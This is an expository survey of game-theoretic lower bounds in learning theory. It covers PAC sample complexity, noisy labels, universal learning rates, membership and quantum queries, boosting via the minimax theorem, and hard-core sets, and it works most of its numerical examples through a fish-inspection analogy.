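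They find that it usually does not, and their argument uses the full minimax theorem. For fixed D, m and ε, they set up a matrix game in which each entry is the probability that a learner's error on a target exceeds ε. The value of the game is the smallest failure probability δ* that a learner designed for D can guarantee. By the theorem, this value stays the same if the opponent first commits to a prior over targets. Given the prior, a learner can draw its predictor at random from the posterior, which does not require knowledge of D.

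This reply is nearly as good as the specialist's. Suppose that after some sample the specialist would output h*, and that the target is further than ε from h* with posterior probability f. The random predictor is drawn from the same posterior as the target, so it is also further than ε from h* with probability f. With probability at least 1 − 2f, both are within ε of h* and therefore within 2ε of each other. The random predictor thus fails at most twice as often as the specialist when it is allowed an error of 2ε instead of ε.

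A difficulty remains because the opponent's worst prior can differ for each D. Darnstädt and Simon use a second game-theoretic argument to obtain a single learner that, for all but a share of about 2/c of the data distributions, has error at most 2ε with failure probability at most cδ*. The share can be measured under any weighting of the distributions, but the weighting must be chosen before the learner is designed.

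### Learners that must choose from the class

The lower bound of order (1/ε) ln(1/δ) + d/ε is tight. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues left open whether some learner always succeeds with that many examples, and Steve Hanneke proved in 2016 that one does. His learner takes a vote among many hypotheses, so its predictor may lie outside the class. A proper learner, which must output a member of the class, can need more examples by a factor of ln(1/ε).

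To see where the logarithm comes from, suppose there are 286 species and the inspector throws back the eleven that are protected. The class consists of all lists of eleven species and has VC dimension 11. Nature picks the eleven at random, and the catch contains the other 275 species in equal numbers and no protected ones, so every label the learner sees is 0. A learner that may output anything can answer 0 everywhere and never make a mistake, but a proper learner has to name eleven species as protected.

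The learner's best choice is to name species it has not seen. After 700 fish, about 21 of the 275 unprotected species are still missing from the sample, and the learner cannot tell them from the eleven protected ones. About two thirds of the names on its list are therefore wrong, and its expected error is about 0.026. The learner of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth guarantees an expected error of at most 11/700, or about 0.016, on every target and every catch.

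For smaller ε, nature increases the number of unprotected species to d/(4ε). As long as at least d of them are unseen, half or more of the learner's list is wrong on average, so its error is at least 2ε. Collecting all but d of N equally common species takes about N ln(N/d) draws, so the proper learner needs on the order of (d/ε) ln(1/ε) examples. Unlike in the previous example, nature has to randomise the data distribution together with the target, because a learner that knew which species were in the catch could just list the eleven missing from it.

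A learner that outputs any member of the class that fits the data can need the same logarithmic factor in its number of examples, as Ehrenfeucht and colleagues report, citing Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. Høgsgaard, Larsen and Zou (2026), in *The Interplay Between Interpolation and Aggregation in Regression*, study how much combining such hypotheses helps when labels are numbers between 0 and 1 and a prediction counts as wrong if it is off by more than γ. They use d_γ, a counterpart of the VC dimension, and the same data distribution with one heavy point. They fix the target and take the worst case over procedures that fit the data, choosing one that is wrong at every point it has not seen.

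Running this procedure on any number of parts of the sample produces hypotheses that are all wrong at the same unseen points. Any rule that returns one of their answers is also wrong there, so d_γ/(32ε) examples are not enough. The median of three such hypotheses, fitted to independent samples, needs only on the order of d_γ/ε examples. Høgsgaard and colleagues show that for some classes every proper learner needs an extra factor of ln(1/ε), so combining three hypotheses can take fewer examples than choosing a single one.

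Lower bounds for ordinary learning also apply to problems that contain it as a special case. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Learning Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought*, Li (2026) considers learners that must reproduce a whole chain of steps, where one wrong step makes the entire answer wrong. The number of examples needed is of order (D + ln(1/δ))/ε regardless of chain length, where D is the Daniely–Shalev-Shwartz dimension, which replaces the VC dimension when there are more than two labels. The lower bound follows immediately because a chain may have only one step, which makes the problem ordinary learning.

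### Noisy labels

So far the labels have always been correct. Suppose now that a careless inspector gives each fish the target's label only with probability (1 + b)/2, which is 52% when b = 0.04. No predictor can match such labels reliably, so the learner aims to do nearly as well as the target. The excess error of its predictor is the probability that the predictor disagrees with a fresh label minus the probability that the target does. If the predictor mislabels a species that makes up a share s of the catch, its excess error rises by sb.

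Suppose the d species are equally common and nature chooses the target's label for each by a fair coin flip. After seeing k fish of one species, the learner's best guess is the label that came up more often, which is right with probability at most (1 + b√k)/2. Each species appears m/d times on average, and the average of a square root is at most the square root of the average, so the learner is wrong about a species with probability at least (1 − b√(m/d))/2. The expected excess error is at least b times this probability. If nature sets b = ½√(d/m), this lower bound is ⅛√(d/m).

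A learner therefore needs at least d/(64ε²) examples to reduce the excess error to ε. With eleven species and ε = 0.01 that is 1,719, many times the number needed when the labels are correct. This gives the learner about 156 fish of each species to tell a 52% coin from a 48% one, since b = 4ε = 0.04.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved a bound of this order, and so did Hans Ulrich Simon. Devroye and Lugosi showed how it depends on L, the rate at which the best hypothesis in the class disagrees with the labels. They put noise only on the rare points and found that the learner needs on the order of Ld/ε² examples. When L is very small, the bound is again of order d/ε. Gentile derived bounds for noisy labels by using measures of information directly, without a prior over targets, and improved logarithmic factors or constants in several models.

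The value of this game is known almost exactly. Kontorovich and Pinelis (2018), in *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model*, compute the smallest worst-case excess error that any learner can guarantee on d shattered points, and describe a learner that achieves it. For each point, the learner predicts the majority label seen there, uses the first label if there is a tie, and tosses a coin if it has seen none.

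The proof fixes the probability of each point and the strength of the noise, and chooses each of the target's labels by a fair coin toss. Under this prior, no learner has a smaller average excess error than the voting learner. The voting learner also does equally well on every target, because swapping the two labels at a point doesn't change its excess error. Its worst-case excess error therefore equals its average, which is no larger than any other learner's average and so no larger than that learner's worst case.

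In the three-threshold game, by contrast, none of the four deterministic best replies to the hard distribution was minimax. Kontorovich and Pinelis remark that von Neumann's theorem would also prove the two sides equal, but their direct argument produces the learner as well.

With one species and one fish, the learner copies the label it sees and is wrong with probability (1 − b)/2. The excess error b(1 − b)/2 is largest at b = 1/2, where it is 1/8. With three fish, the learner takes the majority label and is wrong with probability (2 − 3b + b³)/4. Nature's best choice is then b ≈ 0.37, which gives an excess error of 0.087.

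As the number of examples per point grows, the value approaches 0.16997·√(d/m). Stronger noise makes the learner's mistakes more frequent but reduces the excess error each one adds. The worst case for the learner is b ≈ 0.75√(d/m), where the majority vote is wrong about 23% of the time. For eleven species and an excess error of 0.01, this gives about 3,180 examples, compared with 1,719 from the simple argument.

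Kontorovich and Pinelis also improve the bounds on the probability of a large excess error. The best earlier constants gave an excess error above √(d/(320m)) with probability at least 1/64, and Kontorovich and Pinelis raise this probability to 0.238. They note that a much better constant in the literature comes from a calculation mistake. Once corrected, its proof gives 512 in place of 320, which is worse.

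### One target and a growing sample

Every distribution in this section depends on m, the number of examples. The distribution that makes 62 examples too few gives each rare species 0.8% of the catch, and the rare species must be rarer still to make 1,000 too few. For a fixed target and a fixed catch, the error can fall much faster than the general lower bound as m grows. With the 0.8% species, a learner that remembers the labels it has seen has expected error at most 0.08 × 0.992ᵐ on every target, which is below 0.00003 after 1,000 fish. The general lower bound for 1,000 examples is about 0.0018, but it comes from a different catch, in which each rare species makes up 0.1%.

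Antos and Lugosi object that the usual lower bounds do not show how the error falls as the sample grows for one fixed problem. The bounds are right if someone has to commit to an error bound before knowing anything about the target or the data distribution. But for any finite class, a learner that outputs a hypothesis consistent with its sample has an error that falls exponentially with the sample size on every fixed target and data distribution, however large the VC dimension.

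Antos and Lugosi therefore look for strong lower bounds, in which a learner has large error at infinitely many sample sizes for one fixed target and data distribution. Drawing the target once, from a distribution that doesn't depend on the sample size m, and showing that the average error is large for every m does not prove such a bound. In their counterexample, the domain is the positive integers, the target labels a single integer z with 1, and both z and the data come from a distribution in which i has probability proportional to 1/(i log² i).

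The error averaged over z falls no faster than a constant times (m + 2)^(−5/2), where m is the sample size. But for every fixed z, the error of a learner that answers 1 only for integers it has seen labelled 1 falls exponentially with m. At each sample size, most of the average error comes from integers too rare to have appeared in the sample, and these integers change as m grows.

To exclude this, Antos and Lugosi require that the largest error over targets stay within a constant factor of the average error for infinitely many sample sizes. Some fixed target then has an error close to the average infinitely often.

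Thresholds satisfy the condition. Let the lengths of the fish and the inspector's limit both be uniform between 0 and 1. A new fish of length u falls between two neighbouring lengths l and r from a sample of m fish. The learner is in doubt only if the limit is also between l and r, because it doesn't know on which side of u the limit lies. Its probability of error is at least the smaller of u − l and r − u, which averages 1/(2(m + 2)), or about 0.005 for 100 fish. For the other half of the condition, fix any limit. The learner is in doubt only if the new fish is next to the limit among all m + 1 fish. At most two fish are, and the new fish is equally likely to be any of the m + 1, so the error from cases of doubt is at most 2/(m + 1), about four times the average.

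If k species each have their own minimum length, the same argument shows that for every learner and every η > 0, there is a fixed target on which the learner's expected error exceeds (1 − η)k/(2m) for infinitely many m. Antos and Lugosi extend this to many geometric classes by finding k separate curves along which the class behaves like k independent thresholds. In n dimensions, k is n for half-spaces, 2n for boxes, and hn for neural networks with h hidden threshold units.

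The order of "for every m" and "there is a target" is easy to get wrong in such results. Antos and Lugosi point out that an earlier bound on a learner's total number of mistakes was stated for a single target that works for all m, although its proof allows the target to change with m.

*A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) determines which learning rates are possible for a fixed problem. A rate is universal if a learner achieves it on every data distribution and target, up to constants that may depend on them. For any class with at least three hypotheses, the best universal rate is exponential or 1/m, or the error can fall arbitrarily slowly.

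Which case applies depends on the trees of questions that the class allows. In the simplest kind of tree, each node is a point with two branches for its two possible labels, and the labels along every finite path from the root must match some hypothesis in the class. The rate is exponential exactly when the class has no infinite tree of this kind. Thresholds have an infinite tree that starts at 50 cm, moves to 25 cm or 75 cm depending on the label, and keeps halving the remaining interval forever.

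An infinite tree yields a lower bound of order 1/m from one random target. Nature tosses a coin at each node to choose a path, and gives the kth point on the path probability 2⁻ᵏ. Suppose the learner sees m = 2ᵏ⁻¹ examples, with k at least 2. The kth point and everything below it together have probability 1/m, so the sample misses all of them with probability at least 1/4. The learner then has to guess the label at the kth point, and is wrong half the time. Since that point has probability 1/(2m), the expected error is at least 1/(16m). The path does not depend on m, and the error from the kth point is never more than 1/(2m), so Antos and Lugosi's condition holds. Some fixed path therefore forces an error of order at least 1/m for infinitely many m.

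The VC dimension does not determine the universal rate. For example, suppose there are infinitely many harbours, and the nth has n species of its own. The inspector works in only one harbour and may throw back any set of its species. The class of all such sets shatters the species of every harbour, so its VC dimension is infinite and it is not PAC learnable. But the first fish thrown back identifies the harbour, which leaves only finitely many hypotheses. The class therefore has no infinite Littlestone tree, and the error on every fixed problem falls exponentially.

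Arbitrarily slow rates occur when there is an infinite tree in which each node at level *k* has *k* points and 2^*k* branches, one for each labelling of those points. For any learner and any rate that tends to zero, however slowly, some distribution then makes the error exceed that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. The class of all functions on an infinite domain has such a tree. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) extends the three cases to problems with any bounded number of labels.

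The answer can also depend on how a target is defined. Antos and Lugosi use the class of all finite sets of real numbers to show that a class with infinite VC dimension can have exponential rates. Their target is itself a finite set, and a learner soon sees every member that has positive probability. Bousquet and colleagues only require that hypotheses in the class come arbitrarily close to the true labels. Finite sets can approximate any labelling of the integers in this sense, so the same class then requires arbitrarily slow rates.

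## Learners that choose which points to ask about

So far the student has learned only from the fish in the catch. Suppose instead that the student may hold up any fish and ask the inspector whether it would have to go back. Learning theorists call this a membership query. If there are 1,000 possible minimum lengths, the student can find the right one in ten questions by halving the remaining possibilities each time. The lower bounds for random examples relied on rare species that the sample missed, which isn't a problem for a learner that picks its own points. But such a learner can still have trouble finding something rare when it doesn't know where to look, and the difficulty of that search can be measured with a different game.

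### A point against a distribution over targets

Suppose there are 100 species, and the inspector throws back either nothing or exactly one protected species. The student wants to know whether the inspector throws any back. Let the reference labelling f₀ label every species 0. The alternatives are a class of 100 hypotheses, each of which labels a single species 1. In general, f₀ can be any labelling of a finite domain that is outside a given finite class. The learner has to decide whether the target is f₀ or a member of the class, with probability of error at most δ in either case.

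In the game, the maximising player picks a point x and the minimising player picks a hypothesis h from the class. The payoff is 1 if h departs from f₀ at x, meaning h(x) ≠ f₀(x), and 0 otherwise. Let μ be a mixed strategy over hypotheses and p a mixed strategy over points. By von Neumann's theorem, the value v is

min over μ of max over x of Pr[h(x) ≠ f₀(x)] = max over p of min over h of Pr[h(x) ≠ f₀(x)],

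where h comes from μ on the left and x comes from p on the right. With 100 species, the uniform distribution is best for both players and v = 1/100.

The best μ is a hard distribution. If we fix the learner's coin tosses and every answer agrees with f₀, the learner's m questions form a fixed list, even if it chooses each one based on earlier answers. When we draw the target from μ, each question on the list reveals a difference from f₀ with probability at most v, so the whole list reveals one with probability at most mv. If it reveals none, the learner reaches the same verdict as it would for f₀.

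When the target is f₀, the learner must answer "f₀" with probability at least 1 − δ. When the target comes from μ, it therefore still answers "f₀" with probability at least (1 − δ)(1 − mv), and each time it is wrong. This probability can be at most δ, so

m ≥ (1 − 2δ)/((1 − δ)v).

The argument so far needs only averaging, and any μ gives some bound. The full theorem also gives the learner a strategy with the same v. A point drawn from the learner's best distribution p shows a departure from f₀ with probability at least v, whichever member of the class is the target. The learner draws m points from p and answers "f₀" unless it sees a departure. It is never wrong when the target is f₀, and it misses a member of the class with probability at most (1 − v)ᵐ ≤ e^(−mv). So ln(1/δ)/v questions are enough to keep the probability of error at most δ. This learner ignores the answers when it chooses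 its questions. For δ = 0.1 its upper bound is about 2.6 times the lower bound, so adapting the questions can't reduce the number needed by more than that factor.

For the 100 species and δ = 0.1, the lower bound is 88.9, so a student needs at least 89 questions. Asking about 89 different species chosen at random is enough. If one of them is protected, the student knows the answer. If none is, the student answers "nothing is protected" with probability 0.9 and "one species is protected" with probability 0.1. When nothing is protected, the student errs with probability 0.1. When one species is protected, the questions miss it with probability 0.11, so the student errs with probability 0.11 × 0.9 = 0.099. A student who draws species independently from p needs 230 questions because the draws repeat species.

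In other classes the logarithm is necessary. Suppose there are 1,000 species, and the inspector throws back either nothing or exactly 500 of them, so v = 1/2. For δ = 0.01, the lower bound gives two questions and the upper bound gives ten. The true number is seven, because a random set of 500 avoids six given species with probability 0.015 and seven with probability 0.008.

### Covering a class with points

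The number 1/v can also be described in terms of covering. A point covers a hypothesis if the hypothesis differs from f₀ there. A learner that must never be wrong has to ask about enough points to cover every hypothesis in the class, since it can't rule out one that agrees with f₀ everywhere it asked. When the inspector may protect any 500 of 1,000 species, this takes 501 points.

A fractional cover gives each point a nonnegative weight such that, for every hypothesis, the points covering it have total weight at least 1. The fractional covering number is the smallest possible total weight. In the example, giving each species weight 1/500 produces a fractional cover with total weight 2. Dividing the weights of any fractional cover by their total W gives a distribution, and a point drawn from it covers any given hypothesis with probability at least 1/W. Conversely, dividing the best p by v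 gives a fractional cover with total weight 1/v. The fractional covering number is therefore 1/v.

Arunachalam, Gilani and Mande (2026), in *Optimal Quantum-Classical Separations for Exact Learning*, use a class that takes far more queries to learn with certainty than with a small error. The domain consists of q² blocks, and each point of a block is a pair (x, y) of binary vectors of length q. The target labels every point 0, except possibly in one block, where the label of (x, y) is xᵀAy modulo 2 for an unknown non-zero binary matrix A.

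At least a quarter of the points in the special block have the label 1, so a uniformly random question finds that block with probability at least 1/(4q²). For q = 10, 922 random questions bring the error below 0.1. A deterministic learner needs q² questions in every block, or 10,000 in total for q = 10, because each answer of 0 gives only one linear equation about the q² entries of A, and fewer than q² such equations always leave some non-zero A possible.

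### Measures of query learning

In exact learning, the learner has to identify a target that it knows is in the class. Instead of a fixed f₀, it can at every stage use the more probable label at each point as its reference labelling. An answer that differs from this labelling rules out most of the candidates.

The best-known measure of this problem is the extended teaching dimension, which Tibor Hegedűs introduced in 1995. For a given labelling, take the smallest set of points on which at most one member of the class agrees with it. The dimension is the largest size this smallest set reaches over all labellings, including those outside the class. For the 100 single-point functions it is 99, because answers of 0 at 98 points leave two candidates. Jamieson and Jain (2026) write in *Interactive Machine Learning* that they know of no other explicit measure with nearly matching upper and lower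 bounds when the learner chooses from a finite pool of points. They also point out, as a weakness, that adding a few hard hypotheses to an easy class raises the dimension for the whole class.

Another measure, the splitting parameter, describes how well halving works. It is the largest share such that, from any set of at least two remaining candidates, some question eliminates at least that share whatever the answer is. Arunachalam and colleagues define a similar share, σ, by replacing the set of candidates with any distribution that gives no hypothesis more than probability 1/2. Without this limit, nature could put all its probability on one target, leaving nothing to learn. They also allow fractional weights in the extended teaching dimension, which gives the fractional extended teaching dimension W, and prove that 1/σ lies between W and 2W.

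Their proof applies von Neumann's theorem to the point game with a fixed reference labelling, where nature can put probability at most 1/2 on any hypothesis. The theorem gives a distribution p over points. A hypothesis is detected when a point drawn from p shows that it departs from the reference labelling. Nature's best reply puts probability 1/2 on each of the two hypotheses least likely to be detected, so the value of the game is the average of their detection probabilities. Every hypothesis except the least likely is therefore detected with at least that probability. Dividing p by the value gives weights that rule out all but one hypothesis, as the teaching dimension requires. Conversely, suppose weights with total W rule out all but one hypothesis. Nature must put at least half its probability on the others, so some point reveals a departure with probability at least 1/(2W).

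The quantity σ gives a lower bound on how many questions a randomised learner needs. When the target is drawn from the distribution that achieves σ, a learner that asks m questions sees a less common label with probability at most mσ. If it sees none, it always names the same hypothesis, which is right with probability at most 1/2. Its chance of success is therefore at most mσ + 1/2, so succeeding with probability 2/3 requires m ≥ 1/(6σ).

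Arunachalam and colleagues prove the upper bound using the existence direction of the minimax theorem. Given any prior over the class, their learner asks about the point whose less probable label has the highest probability, and stops when one hypothesis has probability 5/6. Until then, the less probable label at that point has probability more than 1/(6W), so each answer removes on average at least about (log W)/W bits of uncertainty. The initial uncertainty is at most log|H| bits, where |H| is the number of hypotheses, so the learner needs on the order of W log|H|/log W questions on average. This learner depends on the prior, but since there is a good one for every prior, the minimax theorem gives one randomised learner that works for every target.

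### Looking for a needle

Sometimes a learner only has to find a point where the target takes its largest value, as in multi-armed bandits, where someone repeatedly chooses among actions with unknown average payoffs. In *Bandits, Query Learning, and the Haystack Dimension*, Amin, Kearns and Syed (2011) observe that asking about a point can help in two ways. The answer can rule out functions that disagree with it, or the point can be a maximum of some of the remaining functions. For any set F of functions from the class, each question is guaranteed to do one or the other for some share of F, even after the least helpful answer. The haystack dimension is the reciprocal of the best question's guaranteed share, for the set F where that share is smallest.

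When the functions take only the values 0 and 1, and each is 1 somewhere, this is almost the point game. The least helpful answer is always 0, which rules out exactly the functions that are 1 at the point asked about. The haystack dimension is then the value 1/v would have for the all-zero reference labelling if nature could use only uniform distributions over subsets of the functions. It is therefore at most 1/v, and for the 100 single-point functions both are 100.

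A greedy learner asks the question guaranteed to deal with the largest share of the remaining functions. It needs at most the haystack dimension times ln|F| questions, where |F| is the size of the whole class. For the lower bound, Amin and colleagues draw the target uniformly from the worst subset, whose best question deals with a share θ. Later questions can't do much better, because a question that dealt with a much larger share of what remains after the first would already have dealt with more than θ of the original subset.

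They show that the share at step t is at most θ/(1 − tθ). These shares sum to less than 0.37 over the first 0.27/θ questions, so with probability at least 0.63 the learner has not yet found a maximum. The expected number of questions is therefore at least a sixth of the haystack dimension, even for randomised learners. For the 100 single-point functions, this lower bound is 17, while asking in random order takes 50.5 questions on average.

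A function's maximum can be easy to find even when it could be in many places. Amin and colleagues describe a class of functions in which the labels of n points give, in binary, the location of the maximum among 2ⁿ other points. With n = 10, there are 1,024 possible locations, but the haystack dimension is between 10 and 20, and a learner can find the maximum by asking about the ten points.

Learnability is harder to characterise for bandit problems in general. When payoffs are 0 or 1, *Bandit Learnability can be Undecidable* (2023) characterises the optimal number of queries by a quantity related to the teaching dimension. It also constructs classes of payoff functions for which the standard axioms of set theory do not settle whether a learner exists. *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning* (2025) proves that no combinatorial dimension, in a standard sense of the term, can characterise bandit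 learnability, even for finite classes.

### Valiant's model of 1984

Valiant's 1984 paper is the usual reference for PAC learning, but Hanneke, Velegkas and colleagues (2026) point out in *What is Learnable in Valiant's Theory of the Learnable?* that its model was different. The learner sees only positive examples, and it may make membership queries, which ask for the label of a point it chooses. Its predictor may miss a fraction ε of the positive examples, but it must never label a point 1 when the target labels it 0.

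Yao's principle can be used to show that queries don't remove the dependence on the VC dimension. Suppose the inspector protects five of eleven species, chosen at random, and the student sees one protected fish and may ask one question. With ε below 1/2, the student has to name at least three protected species and no unprotected ones. After the first fish, 210 sets of five are still possible and equally likely. The question has two possible answers, so the student can give at most two different lists. Any three species appear together in at most 28 of the 210 sets, so the student succeeds on at most 56 of them, or about 27%.

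The general proof has the same structure. Suppose the learner has M examples and M questions, and the class shatters 9M + 2 points. Nature picks a hidden random set of 4M + 1 of these points to be positive and draws the examples uniformly from it. The M answers allow at most 2ᴹ predictors, and each is acceptable for so few hidden sets that the learner succeeds at most half the time. A learner with ε and δ below 1/2 therefore needs at least (d − 1)/9 examples or at least (d − 1)/9 questions, where d is the VC dimension.

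However, a small VC dimension is not enough in this model. Suppose the inspector throws back either all N species or all but one. This class has VC dimension 1, but the student must never predict "thrown back" for an exempt species. Let ε = δ = 0.1. If no species is exempt and all are equally common, the student must predict "thrown back" for at least 81% of them on average.

Now suppose one species, chosen at random, is exempt. Unless the student asks about it, every observation could also have occurred without an exemption. With k examples and questions in total, the student has seen or asked about any particular species with probability at most k/N. It therefore wrongly includes the exempt species with probability at least 0.81 − k/N. This probability can be at most 0.1, so k must be at least 0.71N.

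This is again the search for a single departure, with "thrown back" as the reference label. The same search also explains a result about half-spaces, the sets of points on one side of a plane. Hanneke and colleagues show that half-spaces are learnable in Valiant's model when the learner may ask about any point of d-dimensional space. When the domain is only the corners of a d-dimensional cube, half-spaces are not learnable, because a plane can cut off any single corner and there are 2ᵈ corners to check.

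Queries do help when the labels of other points indicate where the exception is. Hanneke and colleagues add a second row of N points, whose labels change from 0 to 1 at the position of the exception. The learner can then use binary search on the second row to narrow down where the exception is. This makes the class learnable with queries, though it is not learnable without them.

### Random matrices and random polynomials

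Arunachalam and colleagues use Yao's principle to compare ordinary learners with quantum ones, which can query many points at once in superposition. A 2005 conjecture held that if a quantum learner needs Q queries when there are N points, a randomised learner needs at most on the order of Q² + Q log N. They refute it with a construction, much of which they found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

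A simple version exceeds the conjectured limit. The learner must identify an unknown 10 × 10 binary matrix A, which nature draws uniformly. In each query it picks two vectors z and y and asks whether Az = y modulo 2. Unless earlier answers already determined it, a "yes" gives the learner Az for a z that is linearly independent of those in earlier "yes" answers, so there can be at most ten such answers. A learner with T queries can therefore see at most (eT/10)¹⁰ different sequences of answers, and it outputs one matrix for each. To identify two thirds of the 2¹⁰⁰ matrices correctly, it needs at least 3,618 queries. Counting all possible sequences of yes-or-no answers would give a bound of only about 100. The bound here is higher because almost every answer is "no". For any nonzero z, a random matrix satisfies Az = y with probability 1/1,024.

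The stronger result uses a polynomial P of degree t and a secret slope s, both over a finite field with t⁶ elements. Each pair (x, c) of field elements has a block of t² cells, and the leading bits of P(c + xs) give the position of the block's one marked cell. There are also t⁶ sheets, all blank except sheet s, which lists the coefficients of P. A quantum learner identifies the target with a number of queries proportional to t. An ordinary learner needs about t² queries to find one marked cell, and it must find about t marked cells before the polynomial's values stop looking random.

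To turn this into a proof, Arunachalam and colleagues draw P and s at random and replace the true answers in three steps:

- They answer 0 to every question about a sheet. The learner can notice a difference only after asking about sheet s.
- They replace P by a completely random function. The values of P at any t points are already independent, so the learner would have to find about t marked cells to tell the two apart.
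- They give each block its own random marked cell. This changes an answer only if two of the blocks in question have the same value of c + xs, which happens for at most one slope per pair of blocks.

After these changes, the answers contain no information about s, and the learner can only guess it. For t = 16, the three steps and the final guess together limit the success probability of a learner with 409 queries to about 0.5%. Once t is large, t³/10 queries are too few. The order t³ matches the best known general upper bound for randomised learners, so up to a constant factor no class can have a larger gap.

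## A random hypothesis that is right at every point

The point game also measures how well a class of predictors can imitate a target. Let the reference labelling be a fixed target f on a finite domain X, and let the minimising player pick a predictor h from a finite set H. The payoff is still 1 if h(x) ≠ f(x) and 0 otherwise. A small value, which earlier made the search for a departure slow, here means that a predictor drawn at random from some distribution over H is correct with high probability at every point of X.

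Let v be the value of the game and ε any tolerance. If v ≤ ε, the player who picks predictors has a mixed strategy P that errs with probability at most ε at every point. If v > ε, the other player has a distribution Q over points under which every member of H errs with probability more than ε. Averaging the error over P and Q shows that they cannot both exist. Von Neumann's theorem shows that one of them exists if X or H is finite, but if both are infinite, it is possible that neither exists.

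Suppose the harbour's fish are short, medium or long, and the inspector throws back only the medium ones. If we write 1 for thrown back and 0 for kept, in order from short to long, the target is 010. A student who assumes the rule is a minimum length can choose only 000, 100, 110 or 111. If half the catch is short and half is medium, each of these predictors is wrong on at least half the catch. An equal mixture of 000 and 110 errs with probability 1/2 on short and medium fish and never on long ones, so the value of the game is exactly 1/2.

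If the student also considers maximum lengths, the class gains 011 and 001. The predictor 110 is wrong only about short fish, 000 only about medium fish and 011 only about long fish, so choosing one of the three uniformly at random gives an error probability of 1/3 at every point. No predictor in the enlarged class equals the target, so each one errs on at least a third of the fish when the three lengths are equally common. The value of the game is therefore 1/3. The majority vote of 110, 000 and 011 is 010, which is right at every point but is not in the class.

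### From a slight edge to a vote that is never wrong

Suppose that under every distribution over points, some member of H has error at most 1/2 − γ. By the minimax theorem, there is a distribution P over H such that, at every point, a predictor drawn from P errs with probability at most 1/2 − γ. Draw k predictors independently from P and take their majority vote. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent draws, half or more of them are wrong at a given point with probability at most e^(−2kγ²). If k is more than ln|X|/(2γ²), this probability is below 1/|X|. The expected number of points where the vote fails is then less than 1, so some choice of k predictors has a vote that equals f everywhere.

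For 1,000 points and γ = 0.1, 346 draws are enough to give a random vote a positive probability of being right at every point. For a million points, only 691 are needed. With 576 draws, the vote is right at all 1,000 points with probability at least 99%.

Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, used this game to explain boosting, which turns a learner that barely beats guessing into an accurate one. They concluded that if a target has a weak learner, it equals a weighted majority vote of that learner's hypotheses, with the weights given by an optimal mixed strategy. Lower bounds for learners that protect the privacy of their examples also start from such a distribution over predictors.

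Freund and Schapire find the weights on the predictors, which the theorem does not construct, by playing the game repeatedly. The booster starts with equal weights on all points and calls the weak learner, which returns a predictor with error at most 1/2 − γ under those weights. The booster then multiplies the weight of every correctly labelled point by a factor slightly below 1, rescales, and calls the weak learner again. After (4/γ²) ln|X| rounds, it takes an unweighted majority vote of the predictors. For 1,000 points and γ = 0.1, that means 2,764 rounds with a factor of about 0.934.

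More than half of the predictors must be right on every point. If half or fewer were right on some point, their average accuracy on that point would be at most 0.5. The update rule guarantees that their average accuracy under the booster's weights is less than 0.1 above their average accuracy on any single point, so it would be below 0.6. But the weak learner achieved at least 0.6 in every round. Freund and Schapire's analysis of the update rule also yields a short proof of von Neumann's theorem.

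Their algorithm AdaBoost weights the votes and does not need to know γ in advance. Zhang and Sullivant (2021) note in *More on weak learnability; Margin-based generalization bounds* that after T rounds it mislabels at most a fraction e^(−2Tγ²) of its examples. With 1,000 examples, this bound falls below one example after 346 rounds, which is also the number of random draws needed from the optimal strategy.

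In practice, the booster's points are its training examples, and its vote must also be right about new ones. The error on new data often keeps falling after the training error reaches zero, even though the VC dimension of the possible votes grows with the number of voters, which suggests that long runs should overfit. Zhang and Sullivant explain this with the margin, the weight of the voters that are right about an example minus the weight of those that are wrong. The optimal P has margin at least 2γ at every point. With m training examples, the error on new data is at most the share of training examples with margin at most θ, plus about (1/θ)√(ln|H|/m), however many voters there are.

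The threshold of 1/2 is the value of the one-point game, which a coin toss guarantees without any learning. The threshold changes when the two kinds of mistake have different losses. Suppose the loss is 1 for predicting "thrown back" when the inspector keeps the fish, and 1/4 for the opposite mistake. A student who ignores the fish and says "thrown back" with probability 1/5 has an expected loss of 1/5 whichever label is true, and no other probability guarantees a smaller expected loss.

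Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues prove in *Of Dice and Games* (2024) that any learner with a guaranteed cost below the value of the game between a guess and a label can be boosted to a cost near zero. With two labels, if the two kinds of mistake cost a and b, this threshold is ab/(a + b). Their proof applies von Neumann's theorem three times, once to combine the weak predictors and twice to the game. With more than two labels there are several thresholds. For ordinary error and four labels they are 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4, and a learner whose error lies between two of them can only be boosted down to the lower one.

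### Small sets of hard points

The sampling argument works for any matrix game and for either player. Lipton and Young show that if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, a player whose opponent has c moves can come within ε of the game's value by choosing uniformly from a list of about ln(c)/(2ε²) moves, with repeats allowed. For example, if H contains a million predictors and a single distribution over points makes each of them err with probability at least 0.4, then there is a list of 691 points on which each errs at least 30% of the time, regardless of the size of the domain.

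The contrapositive of the voting argument gives a lower bound. Suppose that, for some k above ln|X|/(2γ²), no vote of k members of H equals f. Then there is a distribution over points under which every member of H errs with probability more than 1/2 − γ. A learner that must output a member of H therefore has error above 1/2 − γ on that distribution, however many examples it receives.

Lipton and Young apply both steps to Boolean circuits. If a circuit's size is the length of its description in bits, there are at most 2ˢ circuits of size s. If n is large and no circuit of size 27ns decides a problem on all n-bit inputs, then no short vote of size-s circuits decides it either, so there is a hard distribution over inputs. Sampling from this distribution produces a list of 9s inputs, and every circuit of size s is wrong on at least one sixth of them.

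### Hard-core sets

A hard distribution may be concentrated on a few points, in which case its hardness implies little about typical inputs. When the target is hard on average, Impagliazzo's hard-core lemma gives a hard distribution that is spread out. Noam Nisan's proof of the lemma uses a variant of the point game.

Let X have 1,000 points, and suppose that every vote of 346 members of H mislabels at least 100 of them. The first player now picks a set of 100 points, and the payoff is the share of the set that the predictor mislabels. Suppose the value were at most 0.4. Then some distribution P over H would have average error at most 0.4 on every set of 100 points. Fewer than 100 points could have an individual error above 0.4, because 100 such points would make a set with a higher average. At every other point, a hypothesis drawn from P errs with probability at most 0.4, so some vote of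 346 draws labels all of those points correctly. That vote mislabels fewer than 100 points, which contradicts the assumption, so the value exceeds 0.4.

The value is therefore above 0.4, so there is a distribution over 100-point sets on which every member of H errs more than 40% of the time. If we draw a set from this distribution and then a random point from that set, each point has probability at most 1/100.

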